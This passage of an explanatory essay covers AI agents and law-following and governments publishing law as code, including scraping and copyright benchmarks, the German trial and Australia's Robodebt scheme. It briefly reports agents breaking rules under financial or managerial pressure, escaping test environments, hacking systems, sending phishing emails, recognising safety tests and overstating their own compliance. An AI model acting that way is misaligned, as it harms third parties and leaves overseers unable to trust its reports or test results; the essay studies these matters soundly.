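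The agents gave reasons for 535 of the 1,260 violations that Imperial and colleagues examined. In about 70% of those 535 cases, the agent found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. This mistake is easy to make because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as allowing scraping. Most of the stated reasons were therefore legal mistakes rather than open defiance, although an agent's stated reason may not be the real one.

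People obeyed prohibitions more often. In a separate test with 180 participants, those given the plain request obeyed them 48.9% of the time, but they also declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites without a prohibition. The comparison is imperfect because participants had to decide whether to press a "scrape" button, which may have made them consider whether they should. Fetching one landing page is also a minor violation, and a court might not enforce terms against a visitor who never accepted them.

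*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested how agents handle copyright when choosing a photo for a commercial website, a T-shirt or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 photos were in the public domain and half were copyrighted. The researchers matched the two halves to look alike, so an agent had to open a photo's data file to find out whether it was copyrighted.

Eleven models chose a copyrighted photo in about 38–50% of runs when the request did not mention copyright. The worst models did no better than random choice, which would pick a copyrighted photo half the time. Telling the models to respect copyright reduced the rate to about 10–25%. People chose copyrighted photos 36.3% of the time without a reminder but almost never with one.

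In a sample of 100 violations, the agent had not opened the data file in about 45. In about 25 others, it had seen the copyright notice but used the photo anyway, sometimes because it assumed, as a human employee might, that the user had already bought the rights. More worryingly, other agents lost track of which photos they had found to be copyrighted.

Reminding an agent of the law can also backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that stating the penalty for a violation could lead agents to weigh the penalty and break the rule. Compliance varied by 46 percentage points across the 12 models tested under identical conditions. Financial incentives and pressure from managers both caused large compliance failures, even when the rule was in the agent's standing instructions.

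Models' answers about their own behavior suggest much greater obedience. A study by Sachdeva and Kolt, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026), gave nine models an adapted version of a well-known survey about why people obey the law. All nine reported near-complete compliance on tasks they might carry out themselves, but their answers differed much more on whether they had an obligation to obey. Given the results on scraping and copyright, a government should not accept a model's own report as proof that it follows the law.

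During tests in 2026, some agents did more serious things than scrape a page. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers described their systems escaping their testing environments and hacking other computer systems. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nächster Alarm* (2026) reported that, to solve a test task, an AI system had tried to infect publicly available software and had sent people phishing emails.

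Knowing the law would not necessarily prevent such conduct. An agent can understand the law and still break it if it gets the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a real company's server for part of the test. Good test results can also mislead, because AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being safety-tested, as Kolt and colleagues point out. An agent might obey the law in the test and break it in real use.

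Any test of law-following also needs an answer key, which means encoding some law. Imperial and colleagues reduced each site's rules to a label, "explicitly prohibited" or not, and checked whether the agent had fetched a page. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025) scored agents on the details they entered in tool calls, which were often limited to fixed options that software could check. A government that required proof of law-following would have to encode much more law, and mistakes in the encoding could determine which agents passed.

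### Lawful ways around the law

An agent that never broke the law could still cause trouble by exploiting gaps in it. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as an open question, because a law-following agent has a strong incentive to look for legal ways to achieve its user's goals. It might use a gap before lawmakers knew about it.

Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to look for such gaps in German law. Germany's constitution requires every government regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision the cited statute does not cover is void. The models found regulations that seem to break this rule.

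One is a July 2026 amendment to the rules on occupational diseases that makes an expert council's working papers confidential. The power to regulate the council comes from section 9(1a) of a social security statute, but according to Ringe and Folkerts the amendment cites only section 9(1). Someone who wanted the papers could argue that the confidentiality rule is void, and a court would have to decide.

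Asking for the papers would not be illegal, so a law-following agent would have no reason to refuse. Asking might not even be wrong, because the constitution requires these citations to keep the government within its powers. Ringe and Folkerts worry more about the number of such gaps. They found many and published only those they thought would not cause serious harm. Courts can deal with an occasional loophole through interpretation, but they might not keep up if anyone with a language model could find hundreds.

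Diakopoulos describes work by Sadler and Sherburn on a more dangerous kind of gap, the "legal zero-day". To qualify, a newly discovered flaw must have serious effects on society before a court can act, and officials must be unable to fix it quickly. The missing citation probably would not qualify, because its effects are small and the government could reissue the rule with the correct citation.

Encoding does not prevent this problem and may even make gaps easier to find. The rule that let a lorry driver postpone a missed weekly rest for a year was precise enough for software to check. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) argues that machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them can find loopholes before lawyers do. Legislators can use the same methods to find loopholes first. A program that compared each new regulation with the powers it cites could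 have flagged the German amendment before it took effect.

Developers could also tell agents to follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt and colleagues treat the method of interpretation as another design choice. An agent that considered purpose might refuse to help the driver postpone his rest, since the law is meant to prevent exhaustion. But it would then refuse something the text allows, based on its own view of what the legislators wanted.

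### Formally verified law as a training signal

Developers could instead try to train models to handle law better. In the system that Heydari and Leowald proposed in 2026, a language model writes rules and a separate program checks them. The system would also use the results of those checks as rewards in training. Rules that pass the formal checks and a set of legal test cases would earn full credit. Well-formed rules that fail a test would earn partial credit, and rules that are not well formed would earn nothing.

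The model would write several versions of the same rule, and training would favour the versions that scored above the group's average. Take the German rule that a period triggered by an event starts the next day. If partial credit is half a mark, three attempts might score as follows:

| Version | Result | Reward | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the day after the event | Passes every test | 1 | More likely |
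| Starts on the day of the event | Fails a test | 0.5 | Little change |
| Adds two dates together | Not well formed | 0 | Less likely |

Heydari and Leowald argue that the model could not cheat, because the checker never rewards a program it cannot certify. But they acknowledge that a program that encodes the wrong rule can still pass. The program that accepted any credit licence would get full marks if no test included a broker with the wrong kind of licence. Software can generate more test cases, but somebody still has to work out the right answers.

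Nobody has yet shown that the method works. Heydari and Leowald state that they have not compared it with other legal AI systems, and they rely mainly on the success of similar training in mathematics. The tax-form experiment by Han and colleagues is the nearest legal evidence, but it repaired programs without training the model.

Even if this training worked, it would teach a model to encode the law, not to obey it. To teach obedience, a developer would have to reward an agent for what it does, such as keeping emails under a litigation hold. If the developer used the food company's gate to decide the rewards, the agent could learn that it may delete the mechanic's warning.

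## Governments that publish law as code

An encoding can block an AI agent's actions, determine its rewards in training or grade its answers in a test. In each case, whoever writes the encoding decides what the agent treats as lawful. The food company could encode its litigation hold however it liked, and a lender could do the same with the credit Act when turning it into a gate. Several governments are considering official encodings that public agencies, companies and AI systems would share.

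### From Better Rules to the OECD consultation

In early 2018 a New Zealand government team spent three weeks on an exercise called Better Rules. Policy staff, legislative drafters and programmers worked together on two existing Acts, the Holidays Act and one that gives low-income homeowners a rebate on local property taxes. The Holidays Act was a good test because employers, including government departments, had been miscalculating holiday pay for years. The team found that a rule is hard to code if nobody had code in mind when writing it. It recommended that mixed teams develop the policy, the text and the code together.

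The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) took up the idea. OPSI's *Seeking your feedback on draft Rules as Code primer* explains that its staff spoke with dozens of people in government, industry and universities before publishing a draft of the primer, *Cracking the Code*, for comment. The OECD used pilots in New Zealand, France and Canada as case studies. In the primer, which Diver quotes, the OECD hoped for "a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself".

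In July 2026 the OECD opened a consultation on how a state could authorise and share executable versions of law already in force, while keeping the text binding and official discretion visible. The consultation focuses less on how governments make rules. The OECD lists what such code has to represent, including exceptions, cross-references, time limits, the ranking of rules and who is responsible for what.

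AI is the main reason for governments to publish law as code now. They may soon have AI systems carry out official tasks, and the OECD wants governments to keep control of the legal logic those systems apply. The OECD also thinks AI could make it possible to encode and maintain far more law than people could by hand.

SPRIND, a German federal agency that funds breakthrough innovation, initiated the consultation. Its *Law as Code* describes three phases, in which participants map existing projects, develop common principles and then create a shared framework for harmonising national systems. The OECD does not appear to have published any results yet.

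SPRIND also wants the state to set binding rules on which AI systems may perform which tasks. Code for a benefits law would specify how to calculate a payment, but a legislature would still have to decide whether an AI system may refuse one.

According to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026), Austria's parliament was due to vote on 15 October 2026 on whether to ask the government for a report about publishing laws as both text and code.

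### Germany's three-year trial

In November 2026 Germany's conference of digital ministers agreed to test law as code. The trial should start in early 2027 and run for three years, with federal, state and local authorities taking part (Hesse 2026, *Gesetze als Programmcode*). The federal digital ministry and the state of Thuringia designed it and plan a shared online workspace for modelling rules, a coordinating office and training for staff who draft or apply the law. Every state may contribute its own cases and should be able to use the results.

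The ministry plans to test rulemapping, a method that draws a legal rule as a tree. Each condition has its own box, linked to the paragraph it comes from, and the boxes are connected by "and", "or" or "either but not both". *Law as Code* (Schmid, 2026), a set of slides by the ministry official who handles the subject, proposes using the same tree first to help drafters write the rule and then to help software apply it. The ministry would automate decisions only as far as a rule's logical structure allows. It also plans to examine other methods, including AI agents.

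The trial will build on a Thuringian project called ReBasE, which since October 2025 has used encoded rules and AI to help process building permits in two districts. Building law is a useful area for examining the limits of automation. Under the model building code that German states adapt, an outer wall generally needs an open strip beside it whose width is 0.4 times the wall's height, or 3 metres if that is greater. A 9-metre wall therefore needs 3.6 metres, and a 6-metre wall needs the minimum of 3. Software can check this from the plans. But in a built-up area without a detailed development plan, federal law also requires a new building to "fit in" with the character of its surroundings.

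Hesse reports that people will continue to decide cases involving discretion. That protection may be too narrow, because in German law discretion means that an official may choose between outcomes, and lawyers do not class "fits in" as discretion. The owner has a right to the permit if the building fits in and meets the other requirements, and a court can decide for itself whether it does. The rule's logical structure doesn't show that "fits in" requires human judgment, since it is a single box in the tree. Whoever draws the tree has to mark that box for a person to decide.

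According to the ministry, the Thuringian software has successfully checked several dozen applications. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many mistakes the software made or whether officials who had not seen its answers would have reached the same conclusions. The new trial could measure both.

### Who owns the tools?

A state that publishes its own code can still depend on a company to write and maintain it. In June 2026, Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) published a tender notice, *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen*, offering up to €4 million for law-as-code software for use in law-making. Up to three suppliers can share the contract, which also allows for training and "legal engineering". Bidders must show that their software can run on the federal government's own infrastructure. The notice's minimum requirements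 do not mention open-source software, though the full tender documents may.

SPRIND has argued for more openness. Another of its pages, also called *Law as Code*, proposes free, open-source editing software and a public repository of official code. But SPRIND has a financial interest in rulemapping, one of the methods. In 2025 it joined a €12 million funding round for Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method, according to SPRIND's *Scaling regulatory AI alleviates bureaucratic burden* (2025). A public innovation agency can properly invest in a technology it believes in, but the investment is a good reason for someone else to judge whether rulemapping works better than Catala or LegalRuleML.

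Open formats would make it easier to change vendors. An Austrian government project in the OECD's database supports international standards for languages such as Prolog, partly to keep the state independent of vendors.

### How Robodebt invented an income

Public ownership did not prevent Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a government department used its own software to demand money that people did not owe. From 2015 to 2019, the software compared the earnings that benefit claimants had reported to the department with those that employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the claimant to explain, sometimes about a job they had left years earlier. If the claimant did not reply or could not supply payslips, the software often spread the employer's total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which could be the whole year.

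But the law based each payment on what the person had earned in that particular fortnight. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Jess works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. Then she loses her job and claims the benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The software divides her income across all 26 fortnights:

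```
averaged income     26,000 / 26                =  1,000
benefit due         500 - 0.5 x (1,000 - 100)  =     50
```

| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Jess reported her income correctly and received the right amount, but the software billed her for A$5,850. Averaging would have been accurate for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It was least accurate for people who moved in and out of work, and those are the people likely to claim unemployment benefits.

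Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but automation let the department do it far more often. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the new system sent roughly that many letters a week. In November 2019, in a case brought by the claimant Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

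A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan might not be lawful without new legislation, but the proposal to cabinet stated that none was needed. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging could not establish a debt, and the department that had asked for the advice did not have it finalised. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

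### What published code could have exposed

An official encoding of the benefits law, published before the scheme began, would have made averaging easier to challenge. If the code had required income for each fortnight, a program that supplied an annual total divided by 26 would have visibly departed from it. A welfare lawyer could have run Jess's case through both and shown the A$5,850 difference. If every step had to be linked to a legal provision, an official would have had to cite a section as authority for averaging, though they could have cited one that did not allow it. Holmes recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

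Much of what went wrong, however, was outside the code. The formula in Jess's case gives the right answer when it receives her real income. Publishing the formula would not have found her payslips, restored the government's burden of proving that she owed money, or brought the lawyers' warnings to cabinet.

Exposing an error like averaging helps only if somebody outside the department can make the department stop. Journalists, lawyers and welfare groups were explaining the problem in public by early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also rejected debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed those decisions nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily use them.

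An official encoding could have made things worse. If the department had encoded its own benefits law, it might have included averaging in the official version. Every charity's benefits calculator and every AI system that relied on that version would then have calculated that Jess owed A$5,850. For this reason, the agency that collects the debts should not have the final say on the code that calculates them.

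### The rule-of-law critique

The most developed criticism of law as code comes from COHUBICOL, a research project in Brussels led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. She argues that code-driven law "freezes" the future. A judge can interpret a rule after seeing an unexpected case, but a programmer has to decide beforehand how the program will treat it. The program then gives every similar case the same answer until somebody changes the code.

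Schmid's slides describe legal rules as essentially models of processes or decisions, and therefore algorithms. On this view, people lose information when they reconstruct the algorithm from the text, and publishing the code avoids this loss. Diver disagrees. In his view, leaving room for interpretation is part of the purpose of legal rules, and they are not "frustrated commands" that only need a machine to carry them out.

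Diver also distinguishes legality from legalism. Under legalism, a ruler issues commands and people comply. Legality lets citizens help make rules, argue about what they mean and challenge how officials apply them. He warns that treating people as "consumers of rules" leaves them only the duty to comply.

Speed makes this worse, because a self-executing program can change somebody's situation before anyone has considered whether the rule fits. Even a program that only asks questions can influence the result, because its designers choose the questions and the form of the answers. Under Robodebt, for example, a claimant could confirm online that an employer's annual total was correct without knowing that the department would treat this as the basis for averaging.

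Supporters reply that most of them have a more modest aim. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey whom Diver quotes, describes rules as code as a way of "applying human intelligence, rather than AI". He wants widely usable code that people can trace to the legislation and that adds no assumptions about how an agency will apply the law. He does not think the main aim is to automate decisions. On this account, an official encoding serves more to help people draft and navigate legislation than to decide cases.

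The text of the law can also exclude people. Diver agrees that it is often obscure, that legal advice is often expensive, and that technology has an important part to play in improving this. A claimant who can run her own figures through the official code can object more easily than one who has only a demand for payment and several hundred pages of legislation.

Both sides therefore accept some uses of code and disagree mainly about how much authority it should have. The OECD's plan falls in the middle of Diver's spectrum, where a government publishes code for businesses to use or delivers services with it. The written law remains binding, but much of daily administration could run on the code.

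Law as code would probably affect how people interpret the law, although the OECD maintains that it would not. An encoder often has to choose between readings, as the speed-limit and election experiments showed, and the state's approval would give that choice more weight. Officials with heavy caseloads will seldom check the program against the statute. Publishing the code gives people a real chance to dispute the government's reading only if the government also publishes the readings it rejected and people can afford to bring a challenge.

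### When the official code is wrong

Giving the text priority settles which version a court should apply, but leaves open what happens to somebody who followed the code and later learns that it was wrong. Suppose that under the official code Jess may keep A$500, and a court later decides that the correct amount was A$450. The government could demand the A$50 difference, but Jess would then be paying for an error the government made.

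A better model is the public ruling in Australian tax law, which protects taxpayers who follow it even if it turns out to be wrong. Taxpayers who disagree with the ruling can still go to court. An official encoding could likewise bind the government but not the citizen. This fits what Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes concluded in 2021 after studying legislation as code in New Zealand, that a coded model is an interpretation of the law, which courts must remain free to reject.

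Liability is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. If a lender's agent breaks the credit Act because the official encoding left out a condition, the lender will blame the government, which may blame its software supplier. The borrower needs to be compensated without waiting for the three to agree on who is liable. According to SPRIND, law as code still needs, among other things, binding procedures for review and authorisation and a clear allocation of state responsibility.

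If ten companies encode a rule separately, they waste effort, but one company's error affects only its own customers. An error in a shared official version affects everyone who uses it, and may be harder to notice because there are fewer other versions to compare it with. The Catala team found the missing rule about one-child families overseas by comparing two encodings written by different people. A government that publishes official code should therefore continue to pay for independent encodings, at least for laws that affect many people.

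Somebody also has to update the code. Links between the text and the code help when parliament amends a section, but a court decision can change the law without changing the text, so no link would prompt an update. The Amato case is an example, since the Act still based payments on fortnightly income afterwards. The maintainers would have to follow court decisions as well as amendments, and keep old versions for disputes about earlier years. BMDS's software contract lasts 48 months, with extensions of up to a year, while many statutes remain in force for decades.

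German law already bars an authority from issuing a fully automated decision unless legislation allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment that courts must respect. Where automation is lawful, a useful decision letter would give the facts that the program used, the version of the code and the provision behind each step. Jess could then see that the program counted A$1,000 of income for a fortnight in which she earned nothing. A tribunal that hears her appeal should begin with the text of the law instead of asking whether the program ran correctly. If she wins because the code is wrong, the government should correct the code for everyone and reopen similar cases. The department did neither when claimants won their appeals over Robodebt.

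### What an AI system could rely on

Suppose Jess asks an AI agent to check her benefit. With an official encoding, the agent would not have to remember the current rates or work out the formula for itself. It could ask the government's system which facts it needs and receive an answer like this:

```
benefit due       A$500 per fortnight
law in force on   3 August 2026
facts used        income this fortnight = 0   (from Jess)
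not decided       "reasonable excuse" for reporting late
legal basis       sections 12 and 14
```

The agent could reasonably rely on the date, the rates and the arithmetic. It should not tell Jess that she has a reasonable excuse, because the system leaves that for a person to decide. The income figure is only as reliable as what she told the agent. If the agent reads the Act and thinks the code has omitted an exception, it should report the conflict to a human adviser, because quietly choosing either version would deprive Jess of the chance to argue about it.

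An agent for the benefits department would need stricter rules, because its mistakes could cost people money. It should accept an income figure only with a record of its source and the fortnight it covers. If it has only an annual total, it should report that it cannot calculate a debt. If it divided that total by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, it could run error-free official code and still bill Jess A$5,850.
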